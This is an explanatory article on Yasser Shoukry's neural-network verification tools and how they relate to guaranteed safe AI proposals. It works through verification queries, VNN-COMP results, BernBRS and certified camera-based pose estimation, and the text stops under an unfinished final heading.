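# Yasser Shoukry's neural-network verification and guaranteed safe AI

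## What guaranteed safe AI asks for and what a neural-network verifier proves

Neural-network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, including untested ones. Yasser Shoukry, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, leads a group that builds verification tools for networks that steer machines such as drones and self-driving cars. Guaranteed safe AI is a more ambitious family of proposals from AI safety, under which an AI system, possibly a very capable one, would come with a quantitative guarantee that its effects on the world stay within agreed limits. The two share much of their method, so results in neural-network verification bear on how far guaranteed safe AI can get.

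A cyber-physical system is a machine together with the computer that controls it. Shoukry's Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab set out to close a gap between two research communities, software verification, which had little to offer on the physics of the machine, and control theory, which covered the physics but neglected the complexity of the software. In UC Irvine's *Shoukry’s Research on Safe Cyberphysical Systems Earns IEEE Early Career Award* (2021), Shoukry said the aim was to "check that these neural networks will always make correct (or safe) decisions". *CAREER*, the abstract of his National Science Foundation project that ran from 2019 to 2024, proposed new mathematical techniques for understanding and designing cyber-physical systems. Much of the effort has gone into verification that scales to larger networks. Other work, which Shoukry's poster for the same project calls "design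 for verifiability", aims to find kinds of network that are fast to verify, so that an engineer can choose one from the start. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a machine's position and orientation from a camera image.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper with seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object that developers mostly check an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, and failing to find bad behaviour does not show that there is none. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Testers also have to assume that the inputs in use will resemble the ones they tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for positive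 evidence that dangerous systems are safe, with the assumptions open to challenge, as regulators already demand for aircraft and nuclear plants.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the modeller is unsure, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

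The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. Writing one is routine for a robot that must stay inside a region, but a rule such as "never harm a person" first requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Its result may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or, more weakly, an estimate that converges as computing power grows. The paper grades verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero, is level 9. According to the paper, strong guarantees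 need level 8 or above.

None of this depends on how developers built the AI or on whether anyone understands how it works internally. The verifier can check each output before anyone uses it, without examining the AI at all. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the proof only has to show that the two programs do the same job. It doesn't have to cover the language model. Verifying a neural network is therefore one of several routes to a guarantee, though it is the natural one when a network has to act many times a second and its outputs are steering commands. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is similarly broad, and its entry on "guaranteed safety by design" covers verified program synthesis, world models with formal guarantees and the assembly of systems from smaller verified components.

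### Outputs and outcomes

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why a world model is needed. One prototype used 45 small neural networks that take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advise either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of these networks, including that they never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

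That is a strong statement about advice, but it does not establish that the two aircraft will miss each other. A sensor may misreport the intruder's course, the aircraft may turn more slowly than the advice presumes, or the intruder may turn as well. In symbols, write N for the network, X for a set of inputs and Y for the permitted outputs. The claim about inputs and outputs is that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Now let s be the physical state, h the sensor that turns a state into a network input, and f the law that gives the next state from the current state, the network's command and a disturbance w such as wind:

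s(t+1) = f( s(t), N(h(s(t))), w(t) )

The claim about outcomes is that s(t) stays in a safe set at every step, for every permitted starting state and disturbance. This claim involves f and h as well as N, so if f or h is wrong, the theorem can hold for the model but fail for the aircraft. A proof about N alone can serve as one step towards the larger claim. Dalrymple and colleagues say that without a world model, one can verify only specifications over inputs and outputs.

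Sometimes, though rarely in physical control, a network's output is nearly the same thing as the outcome. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The property was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. The network produces the schedule itself, so the check needs no model of physics. The verifier proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found that it fails for some.

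The verifier in that case was Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Clark Barrett of Stanford University co-authored both tools and the guaranteed safe AI paper, which includes neural-network verification among the work its proposals build on. In *GSAI Seminar April 2026*, Lummis (2026) invited followers of the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars to a talk by Samuel Teuber on provably safe neural-network controllers for cyber-physical systems, a subject close to Shoukry's own.

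Shoukry is not an author of the framework paper, and having done postdoctoral research with Sanjit Seshia, who is one, does not mean Shoukry endorses it. Reading the Irvine group's results as evidence about guaranteed safe AI is an outside assessment, not a view attributed to Shoukry. The comparison is reasonable because the problems match. On another *CAREER* poster, Shoukry cites as motives the lack of widely accepted mathematical specifications for AI agents and the fact that a formally verified system may still fail because the model differs from the real system. These are the specification and world-model problems.

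### A verification query, worked through

A verification query is the question whether every input in a given set produces an output in a permitted set. Khedr (2023), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that Shoukry supervised, treats it as a search for a counterexample: an input from the given set whose output breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the property holds. (The vocabulary can trip a newcomer. Khedr labels a proved property SAT, for "satisfied", while Marabou reports UNSAT for the same result, because the counterexample it looked for cannot exist.)

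The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two such units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A person can tell that y is at most 1 for every permitted x because y is the absolute value of x, but a program has to determine this from the weights alone.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries ranges through the network one unit at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to be useful. The method doesn't account for the fact that both units take the same x as input and so can't both output 1. Khedr gives this as the reason interval bounds are usually very loose.

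A better method keeps x in the bounds. Suppose a unit's input z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The ReLU's graph is a bent line, and a straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it everywhere:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This upper bound, together with the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least z, encloses the bent line in a triangle. Replacing the exact function with such a larger, simpler region is called relaxation. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x cancels when the two bounds are added, leaving exactly 1, which proves the property.

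Splitting into cases also proves it. If x is at least zero, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most zero, the first unit is off and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Both methods succeed on this query, but relaxation can fail where splitting does not. Katz and colleagues use as their running example a network of the same size whose output always equals its input, which can be written as y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose the property to check is that the output never exceeds the input by more than 1/4. At x = 0, the triangle lets the first unit output anything up to 1/2 while the second outputs 0, so the relaxed problem contains a point where y is 1/2 too high. No real input produces that point, but the relaxation can't exclude it and can only return "unknown". Splitting on the sign of x gives y = x in both cases, which proves the property.

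A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Relaxation alone is sound but incomplete. Exhaustive splitting is sound and complete but takes longer, so practical tools relax first and split only on units where the relaxation is inconclusive. Marabou works this way, as does PeregriNN, the verifier central to Khedr's thesis.

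Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm, and a program that implements a sound algorithm can still have bugs. The auditable proof certificate that guaranteed safe AI demands therefore offers more assurance than the answer "verified" alone. Marabou 2.0 can optionally produce such a certificate. It records the tree of case splits and, for each final case, a short algebraic proof that the constraints contradict one another. A separate checker then checks the tree. As Wu and colleagues describe the tool, only some of its features work in this mode, and parallel solving is not yet among them, so the verifier could not produce certificates at its fastest setting.

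### Undecided units and NP-hardness

Bounds on a unit's input often determine its behaviour in advance. For example, if the input is positive over the whole query, the unit passes it on unchanged. A unit is undecided when its input could have either sign. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so k of them have up to 2^k combinations. Within any one combination the network is a linear function, which standard optimisation software handles quickly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of combinations.

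That number is an upper bound. In the example above, two undecided units would allow four combinations, but x and −x cannot both be positive, and two cases were enough. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of these networks because, in practice, the search could ignore or discard many of the units. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

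Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input of the forbidden kind is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer every such query correctly in time polynomial in the network's size.

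This theorem is about the worst case over all networks. A particular network may be easy to verify, as ACAS Xu was for some properties. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", or schemes that check an AI's outputs one at a time instead of verifying the network.

The hardness of verification does affect certificates, mainly those showing that a property holds. A counterexample is short and easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. A proof that no counterexample exists may need a branch for every case, and if NP and co-NP differ, as is commonly conjectured, some true properties have no short proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people need to trust only a simple proof checker, perhaps a few hundred lines of code. The checker can be that small, but it still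 has to read the whole proof, however long it is.

Shoukry's "design for verifiability" starts from the same theorem. Since verifying arbitrary networks is hard, the approach is to build networks that avoid the hard cases. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the number of ReLU units as the parameter that makes the problem hard, and judges it unlikely that any practically useful class of networks can be verified in polynomial time. But it leaves open whether fixing another parameter, such as a network's structure or dimensionality, would make the problem tractable. Shoukry proposes changing both the structure and the ReLU itself. Khedr reports that a new activation function made verification simpler but training slower.

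## How far the verifiers scale and how they compare in VNN-COMP

Shoukry's group has tried three ways to make large networks easier to verify. PeregriNN works on ordinary ReLU networks and is designed to split cases in a good order. FastBATLLNN accepts only networks with a special structure. DeepBern-Nets replace the ReLU with a different activation function. PeregriNN and FastBATLLNN have competed against other groups' tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

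### PeregriNN: choosing which unit to split

Haitham Khedr, James Ferlez and Shoukry published PeregriNN in 2021. The tool first computes bounds on every unit, then solves a linear program that combines a relaxed version of the network with the negation of the property. If the linear program has no solution, the property holds. If it has one, PeregriNN can run the original network to check whether the solution is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the solution is an artefact of the relaxation, and the tool has to split a unit.

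The order of splitting can determine whether a verifier checks a handful of cases or millions. PeregriNN chooses the order by adding a penalty to the linear program. The solver then looks for a relaxed point that violates the property while keeping the units as close as possible to true ReLU behaviour. Any unit that still deviates is probably one the violation depends on.

The effect can be seen in the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where relaxation alone could not prove that y never exceeds x by more than 1/4. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the relaxation lets the two units overshoot. The relaxed output is x + e₁ − e₂, so a violation occurs only if e₁ − e₂ exceeds 1/4. The penalty drives e₂ to zero and leaves e₁ at about 1/4, so the first unit is the one to split. On either side of the split, the first unit is exact, so e₁ is zero and no violation remains.

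In deeper networks, the penalty also pushes the deviations towards the layers nearest the input. PeregriNN splits there first because fixing an early unit narrows the ranges of the units after it. These heuristics tend to shorten the search, but the worst case is still exponential.

### FastBATLLNN: counting regions

A Two-Level Lattice (TLL) network computes a maximum of minima of linear functions. It has N linear functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N and M lists of them, S₁, …, S_M, known as selector sets. Its output is

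f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in S_j of ℓ_i(x) ).

This is still a ReLU network, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and a minimum works the same way.

FastBATLLNN checks whether each output stays within fixed limits. Suppose the property is f(x) ≥ c. For each linear function, the points where ℓ_i(x) = c form a hyperplane, which is simply a line when there are two inputs. On one side of it the function is above c and on the other side below. Together the hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and within any one region no function crosses c. The output falls below c in a region exactly when every selector set contains at least one function that is below c there. The tool therefore lists the regions that meet the permitted input set and tests each. (The opposite property, f(x) ≤ c, is easier. A violation needs a single selector set whose functions all exceed c, and one linear program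 per selector set can look for that.)

The cost depends on the number of regions. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

of them, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 64 lines in a plane this comes to 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081. In five dimensions, the number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network, 64 hyperplanes can make 8,303,633 regions. The total grows roughly as n to the power d, so doubling the number of hyperplanes multiplies the regions by about 4 in the plane and by about 32 in five dimensions. From 64 dimensions upwards, 64 hyperplanes can produce every combination of sides, which is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

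The group claims that FastBATLLNN runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons, but only "for a fixed input dimension", according to the tool's description in Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. This bound is an advantage for a controller with two or five inputs, but it is useless for a camera image with thousands of inputs.

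### DeepBern-Nets: reading bounds off the coefficients

In a DeepBern-Net each unit applies its own learned polynomial, written in Bernstein form. On an interval from l to u, a polynomial of degree n is

σ(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + c_nB_n(z),

where the B_i are fixed basis polynomials and training sets the coefficients c_i. The basis polynomials are never negative on the interval and always add up to 1, so σ(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients. It must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. A verifier can thus bound the unit by looking at a short list of numbers.

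The degree-2 polynomial with Bernstein coefficients 0, 1, 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 is 2z(1 − z). Its maximum is 1/2, but the coefficients only give an upper bound of 1. Halving the interval tightens the bound to exactly 1/2, because repeatedly averaging neighbouring coefficients gives 0, 1/2, 1/2 for the left half and 1/2, 1/2, 0 for the right.

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, report that bounding the outputs of Bernstein networks takes a few seconds, even with millions of parameters. The basic method still uses interval arithmetic to combine units between layers, so it can lose the dependence between units that share an input. It also doesn't apply to existing ReLU networks. Someone has to train a Bernstein network instead, or train one to imitate the original.

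### The 2022 competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and properties in a standard format and runs the tools on rented cloud machines. A benchmark is a set of related queries, and the person who proposes it sets a time limit for each query. The limits for a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. In 2022 a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proved the property or found a counterexample, and lost 100 points for a wrong one. The two fastest tools on each query got a small bonus. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100.

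PeregriNN came sixth of eleven with 399.0 points. The winner, α,β-CROWN, a tool from several American universities, had 1274.9. PeregriNN scored lower partly because it entered only 7 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN entered all 13. Its average score on the benchmarks it entered was also lower, at about 57 out of 100 compared with about 98 for α,β-CROWN. According to Müller and colleagues, the top three tools all combined linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors, while PeregriNN ran on ordinary processors. PeregriNN gave no incorrect results and finished just ahead of Marabou, which had 372.2 points and one incorrect result.

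FastBATLLNN came ninth with 100 points, the top mark on the only benchmark it could enter. Ferlez had proposed that benchmark, which consists of randomly generated TLL networks with two inputs, one output and between 8 and 64 linear functions. FastBATLLNN answered 32 queries correctly, with 21 counterexamples and 11 proofs. It ran on the weakest machine available, with two virtual processors, while PeregriNN and most other entrants used machines that cost about three dollars an hour. The result supports the case for designing networks to be verifiable, but only for synthetic networks with two inputs, on a test that came from the tool's own developers.

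### The 2026 competition

Neither PeregriNN nor FastBATLLNN was among the 13 entrants in 2026, though the competition still used Ferlez's TLL benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won the main track again, with 2344.0 points. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6, ahead of the French tool PyRAT with 1813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck answered 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 queries, and α,β-CROWN answered 3,164.

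Verifiers now solve the older problems much faster. The 186 ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of the slower queries took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds and Vibecheck 18.1 seconds.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and SobolBox solved all 32 TLL queries, and two other tools each solved 31. General-purpose verifiers can now handle the networks that FastBATLLNN was built for, at least at these sizes. The 2026 rules gave no bonus for speed, so the scores don't show whether a specialised algorithm would still be faster.

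SobolBox got its perfect score by sampling inputs and searching for the extremes of the output, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. Sampling was enough to get every answer right with two inputs, but on the safeNLP benchmark's sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox answered 18.8% of the queries and proved no properties.

The sizes of the networks vary enormously, and parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

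| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per query | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| TLL networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

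The TLL networks reach 67 million parameters only because the benchmark rewrites them as ordinary fully connected networks, in which most weights are zero. VGGNet16 is twice that size, but some of its queries change only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their queries. Their proposers had already removed the queries that a simple method could prove, and transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than plain ReLU networks do.

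Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools had no incorrect results. The penalty for an incorrect result had risen to 150 points.

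A clean record means only that nobody found an error in the tool's answers. When tools give conflicting answers, the organisers accept the one backed by a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds an input that refutes it. ACT answered "holds" on all 200 vision-transformer queries, far more than any other tool, and received full marks. The proposers had excluded most queries with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" would have scored the same. Two benchmarks in the main track reduce this problem by including queries whose answers the proposers already know, and one of them exposed α,β-CROWN's single error. The competition does not yet require tools to provide proof certificates.

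### BernBRS: working backwards from an output

The verifiers in the competition check what outputs a given set of inputs can produce. BernBRS, which Ibrahim Albool and Shoukry released in November 2026, works backward from a set of outputs to the inputs that lead there, called the backward reachable set. If the target is a crash, for instance, this set contains every starting point that ends in one. Its shape is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so BernBRS computes an inner and an outer approximation. Every input in the inner approximation provably reaches the target, and every input outside the outer approximation provably does not.

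BernBRS applies to DeepBern-Nets. It first encloses each activation between two parallel lines, whose heights come from the Bernstein coefficients. It then carries these lines through the layers to get two linear functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), that always bound the network's output from below and above. If the target is "output at most h", BernBRS includes inputs with U(x) ≤ h in the inner approximation and rules out inputs with L(x) > h. It also works backwards from the target through the layers, discarding inputs that cannot reach it.

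The program has to split whatever remains undecided into smaller pieces. PeregriNN uses its penalty to decide where to split, but BernBRS can calculate where to split. The gap U(x) − L(x) is exactly the sum of each unit's contribution, which is the distance between the unit's two lines times the strength of its influence on the output. Halving a unit's range removes about three quarters of its contribution. The program compares the best such split with the best split of an input and takes whichever should shrink the gap more. It can also split several units at once. Cutting p units into three ranges each would make 3^p pieces, but BernBRS makes at most 2p + 1 by keeping together the narrow middle ranges that hold nearly all the inputs.

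Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters for handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. Each query allowed small changes to every pixel of an image, and they set the target so that about half of the permitted inputs reached it. They then used sampling to estimate how much of the true set the inner approximation covered.

The inner approximation covered less of the true set as the networks grew wider. In networks with four hidden layers, going from 100 to 500 units per layer reduced coverage from 43–65% to 37–48% when training limited how steeply activations can rise, and from 16–70% to 2–14% when training used a method meant to help certification. The worst case was a photograph classifier with 2.3 million parameters, where coverage was 1.8%. The outer approximation also did poorly there, with a ratio of 0.508, when returning the whole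 box of inputs would have given about 0.5.

BernBRS can run on networks of this size in under three minutes per query, but on some of them it certifies almost nothing. The fixed budget of 400 splits may explain part of the drop. In separate tests on small two-input networks, a larger budget brought coverage back to 90%. The comparison method, an older approach adapted to Bernstein networks, did worse, with an empty inner approximation in all 108 runs. But Albool and Shoukry wrote that adaptation themselves, and they left out two newer methods because those handle only ReLU networks. The networks' accuracy is also a limit, since the weakest photograph classifier was right only 48.2% of the time.

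The most ambitious test was on TinyBERT, a small language model that the authors had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. BernBRS cannot analyse TinyBERT itself, so the authors trained a Bernstein network, the "student", to imitate its last block and classifier. The proof does not cover the three earlier blocks. The student gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences.

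They took 43 sentences that both models classified correctly, let one word in each vary, and checked which replacements would provably leave the label unchanged. The input set was a box around the 312 numbers that represent the word, so the replacements did not have to be synonyms. Across all the sentences, the boxes contained 6,321 real words. BernBRS proved that the student kept the label for 6,320 of them. One of these was "ruthless", which replaced "brutal" in a sentence praising an actor's "brutal form of charisma".

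TinyBERT also kept its label for all 6,321 words when Albool and Shoukry tried them. This is good evidence that the student is a faithful surrogate on those words, but they say it is no guarantee for TinyBERT. The proof covers every point in the student's certified box, while the check on TinyBERT covers only those words.

### The distance to current language models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and over 400,000 times as many as the largest network in the BernBRS tests. These ratios are a poor guide to how much harder a proof would be, because even the best verifier in the competition can fail on a transformer with 76,000 parameters.

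Input dimension is a separate obstacle. The TinyBERT test varied the 312 numbers that represent one word. A thousand-token prompt, with several thousand numbers per token, contains millions of numbers. A verifier could fix most of the prompt and vary only a small part, as BernBRS does, but the guarantee would cover only prompts nearly identical to the chosen one.

The type of property may matter most. Today's verifiers check properties such as whether a label stays the same or a number stays below a limit. Proving that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon would require a mathematical definition of such help, over long answers that the model produces one token at a time. The safeNLP benchmark addresses chatbots, including whether they recognise a question about being a robot, but its networks have about 4,000 parameters and receive sentences that a much larger language model has already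 turned into numbers. The tools do not verify the larger model.

Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by checking the network's output rather than the network itself, as in their example of translating C into Rust. The difficulty of the proof then depends on the output and its specification, not on the size of the network.

Vibecheck is a partial example of this approach. Its users don't need a proof about the Claude model that wrote it, because they can test the program directly. Its counterexamples are easy to check, but when it reports that a property holds, users still have to trust the AI-written code. A proof certificate with each such answer would remove the need for that trust, and Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

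Checking outputs is harder for a machine in motion because the check needs a reliable estimate of position and a model of the physics and has to finish before the next command is due.

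## Specifying what a camera-based network should do

Verification queries about ACAS Xu are easy to write because "the intruder is close and on a collision course" is a range of distances and angles. A camera-based network takes pixel values as input, and nobody has a ready formula for the set of images that show a runway, or that show it from 800 metres away. A verifier therefore can't check "detect the runway" directly.

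The usual substitute is robustness to small pixel changes, which many of VNN-COMP's image benchmarks test. Given an image that the network labels correctly, this property requires the same label for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount. Those images form a box of inputs, which verifiers are built to handle.

A network that answers "runway" to every image meets this requirement without perceiving anything. Robustness also covers the wrong changes. When an aircraft moves slightly, the edge of a white stripe shifts in the image, and the pixels along it switch between black and white, the largest change a pixel can undergo. The next frame of an ordinary approach may therefore lie outside the box, and the box contains many speckled images that no camera would produce on a normal flight. Robustness is worth proving as a defence against sensor noise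 or small-scale tampering, but it only relates an image to its neighbours. A specification of correct perception must relate the image to the place where the camera took it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) say in *Refining Perception Contracts* that the core technical challenge in proving camera-guided flight safe is that the perception network has no specification. Shoukry's group has approached this problem by modelling the camera mathematically.

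### NNLander-VeriF: adding the camera to the network

As before, s is the aircraft's state, h is the sensor (here a camera) and N is the network, which now turns an image into a steering command. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) rewrote h as a ReLU network and joined it to N. The inputs of the combined network N(h(s)) describe where the aircraft is, so an existing verifier can check whether every position in a region leads to a permitted command. The combined network also has only a few inputs, whereas N alone takes all 256 pixels of their 16-by-16 images.

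A ReLU network can't compute perspective exactly, because perspective requires dividing by distance and the network is piecewise linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by the points where the two ends of a runway edge would fall on the image, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. The division then happens outside the network, and the network only draws a line between two given points. For each pixel, it tests whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides by comparing the signs of linear expressions. ReLUs can do this because |a + b| equals |a| + |b| exactly when a and b do not have opposite signs. Drawing one runway edge takes 68 ReLU units per pixel, and drawing both edges takes 34,816 units in total. The weights of these units follow from the camera's parameters, so they need no training.

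The controller that Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested had two layers of 128 units and was trained on recorded landings. They divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and used a model of the aircraft's motion to work out how much the command could vary within a cube. They passed the resulting queries to PeregriNN, which took 76 seconds per cube on average. At that rate, checking every cube in turn would take about three and a half days. The method is sound but incomplete, and they report that it showed the controller never enters one specified unsafe combination of altitude, distance and pitch.

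The camera model has no noise and draws only straight lines. Its size grows with the number of pixels, and at 640 by 480 pixels the same construction would need about 42 million units.

### The 2023 landing estimator

NNLander-VeriF also assumed that the runway was the only thing in view. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, allowed other objects in the scene and set out to estimate the aircraft's position. Their method divides the possible positions into cells. For each cell, the camera model yields a mask that keeps every pixel the runway could light up from some position in the cell and removes the rest of the image. A second filter checks whether the remaining line has an angle and offset that the runway could have from that cell. The method then returns the best-matching cell as the set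 of positions the aircraft could be in.

An ordinary, unverified neural network also estimates the position. If its estimate lies in the matching cell, the system keeps it; otherwise, the system uses the centre of the cell. The error bound therefore holds however badly the network performs. Guaranteed safe AI would similarly check an AI's output without verifying the AI itself. The bound does require that nothing else in view looks like a runway and that no clutter touches the pixels close to the real one.

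Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filters on a model runway 30 centimetres long. They used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, and a motion-capture system to measure the true position. With 27 cells and 1,320 images, they report errors of 0.0777 and 0.045 for two images, in a measure that combines metres and radians. Both errors were within the certified limit. A standard line detector, run on one of the same images, detected several false lines.

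### Geometric generative models

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the camera model from lines to any flat shape made of convex polygons, such as a road sign or a set of runway markings. It also goes from a single angle to the camera's full pose, which consists of three position coordinates plus roll, pitch and yaw.

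The geometric generative model (GGM) takes a pose and calculates where each corner of the target falls on the image. It then tests every pixel against every edge. A pixel is inside a convex polygon if it lies on the same side of all the polygon's edges, which the GGM checks with sign comparisons like those in NNLander-VeriF. Finally, it combines the polygons into one black-and-white image. The GGM represents the runway markings as 19 polygons with 76 corners in total.

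This gives "detect the runway" the definition it lacked. An image shows the runway if the GGM would produce that image from some pose in the permitted region. The definition depends only on shape, so a painted copy of the markings would also count.

Santa Cruz and colleagues use the GGM as a decoder, from pose to image, and train an encoder to go from image to pose. The specification is a limit on the encoder's error. Its derivation uses these quantities:

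- ξ is the true pose, Dec(ξ) is the GGM's image for that pose, and Enc(I) is the encoder's estimate from an image I.
- η is the grid distance. Every pose in the region lies within η of some pose on a test grid.
- ε is the encoder's largest error on the grid.
- L_dec and L_enc are Lipschitz constants, which limit steepness. Moving the pose by d changes the image by at most L_dec·d, and changing the image by d changes the estimate by at most L_enc·d.
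- δ is the identifiability constant. Two poses that produce the same image are at most δ apart.
- n̄ is the noise limit, the greatest allowed distance between the real image and the GGM's. In black-and-white images, k wrong pixels make a distance of √k.

Suppose the camera is at ξ, and let ξ′ be the nearest grid pose. Noise shifts the estimate by at most L_enc·n̄. The clean image might equally have come from a pose up to δ away from ξ, and so up to δ + η away from ξ′. Its estimate therefore differs from the estimate at ξ′ by at most L_dec·L_enc·(δ + η). The estimate at ξ′ is wrong by at most ε, and ξ′ is itself at most η from ξ. Adding the four amounts, and rounding the last η up to δ + η, gives

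error ≤ (δ + η)(L_dec·L_enc + 1) + L_enc·n̄ + ε.

This example uses invented numbers and covers position only. Let η be 10 mm, δ 2 mm, L_dec 0.5, L_enc 0.4 and ε 20 mm, and allow 25 wrong pixels, so n̄ is 5. The bound is 12 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 5 + 20 = 36.4 mm. Halving η to 5 mm would lower it to 30.4 mm if ε stayed the same, but with six pose coordinates the finer grid would have 64 times as many poses.

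### Measured errors

The synthetic experiments used about 1.6 million grid poses for a slow-vehicle sign and about 5.7 million for the runway markings. The grid distances were 50 mm and 5 degrees. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_dec to 1 and δ to 0, and the published bounds include no noise term.

| Target | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 375 mm, 15.98° | 434 mm, 21.81° |
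| Runway markings | 1,963 mm, 24.46° | 2,033 mm, 31.45° |

The encoder's worst error, ε, makes up most of each bound, so better training would tighten the bounds more than a finer grid would. The current runway guarantee is useful only to a controller that can tolerate errors of two metres and 31 degrees.

Classical geometric methods were usually more accurate when they worked. On the sign, a method called IPPE had a median position error of 3.8 mm and a maximum of 79.4 mm, compared with 57.3 mm and 339.3 mm for the encoder. But IPPE returned a usable answer for only 85.9% of the poses, and its worst rotation error was 79 degrees. The encoder returned an answer for every pose, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.54 degrees.

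The evidence from real images is more limited. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared the GGM's images of the sign with event-camera images, corners were up to about 3 pixels apart at a resolution of 640 by 480. The test on the runway among clutter uses the same pose region, 27 cells and 1,320 frames as the 2023 experiment. The paper reports errors for twelve sample frames and gives no summary for the rest. The encoder is fast enough, processing all 27 cells in about 4 milliseconds.

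### Does the bound cover every pose?

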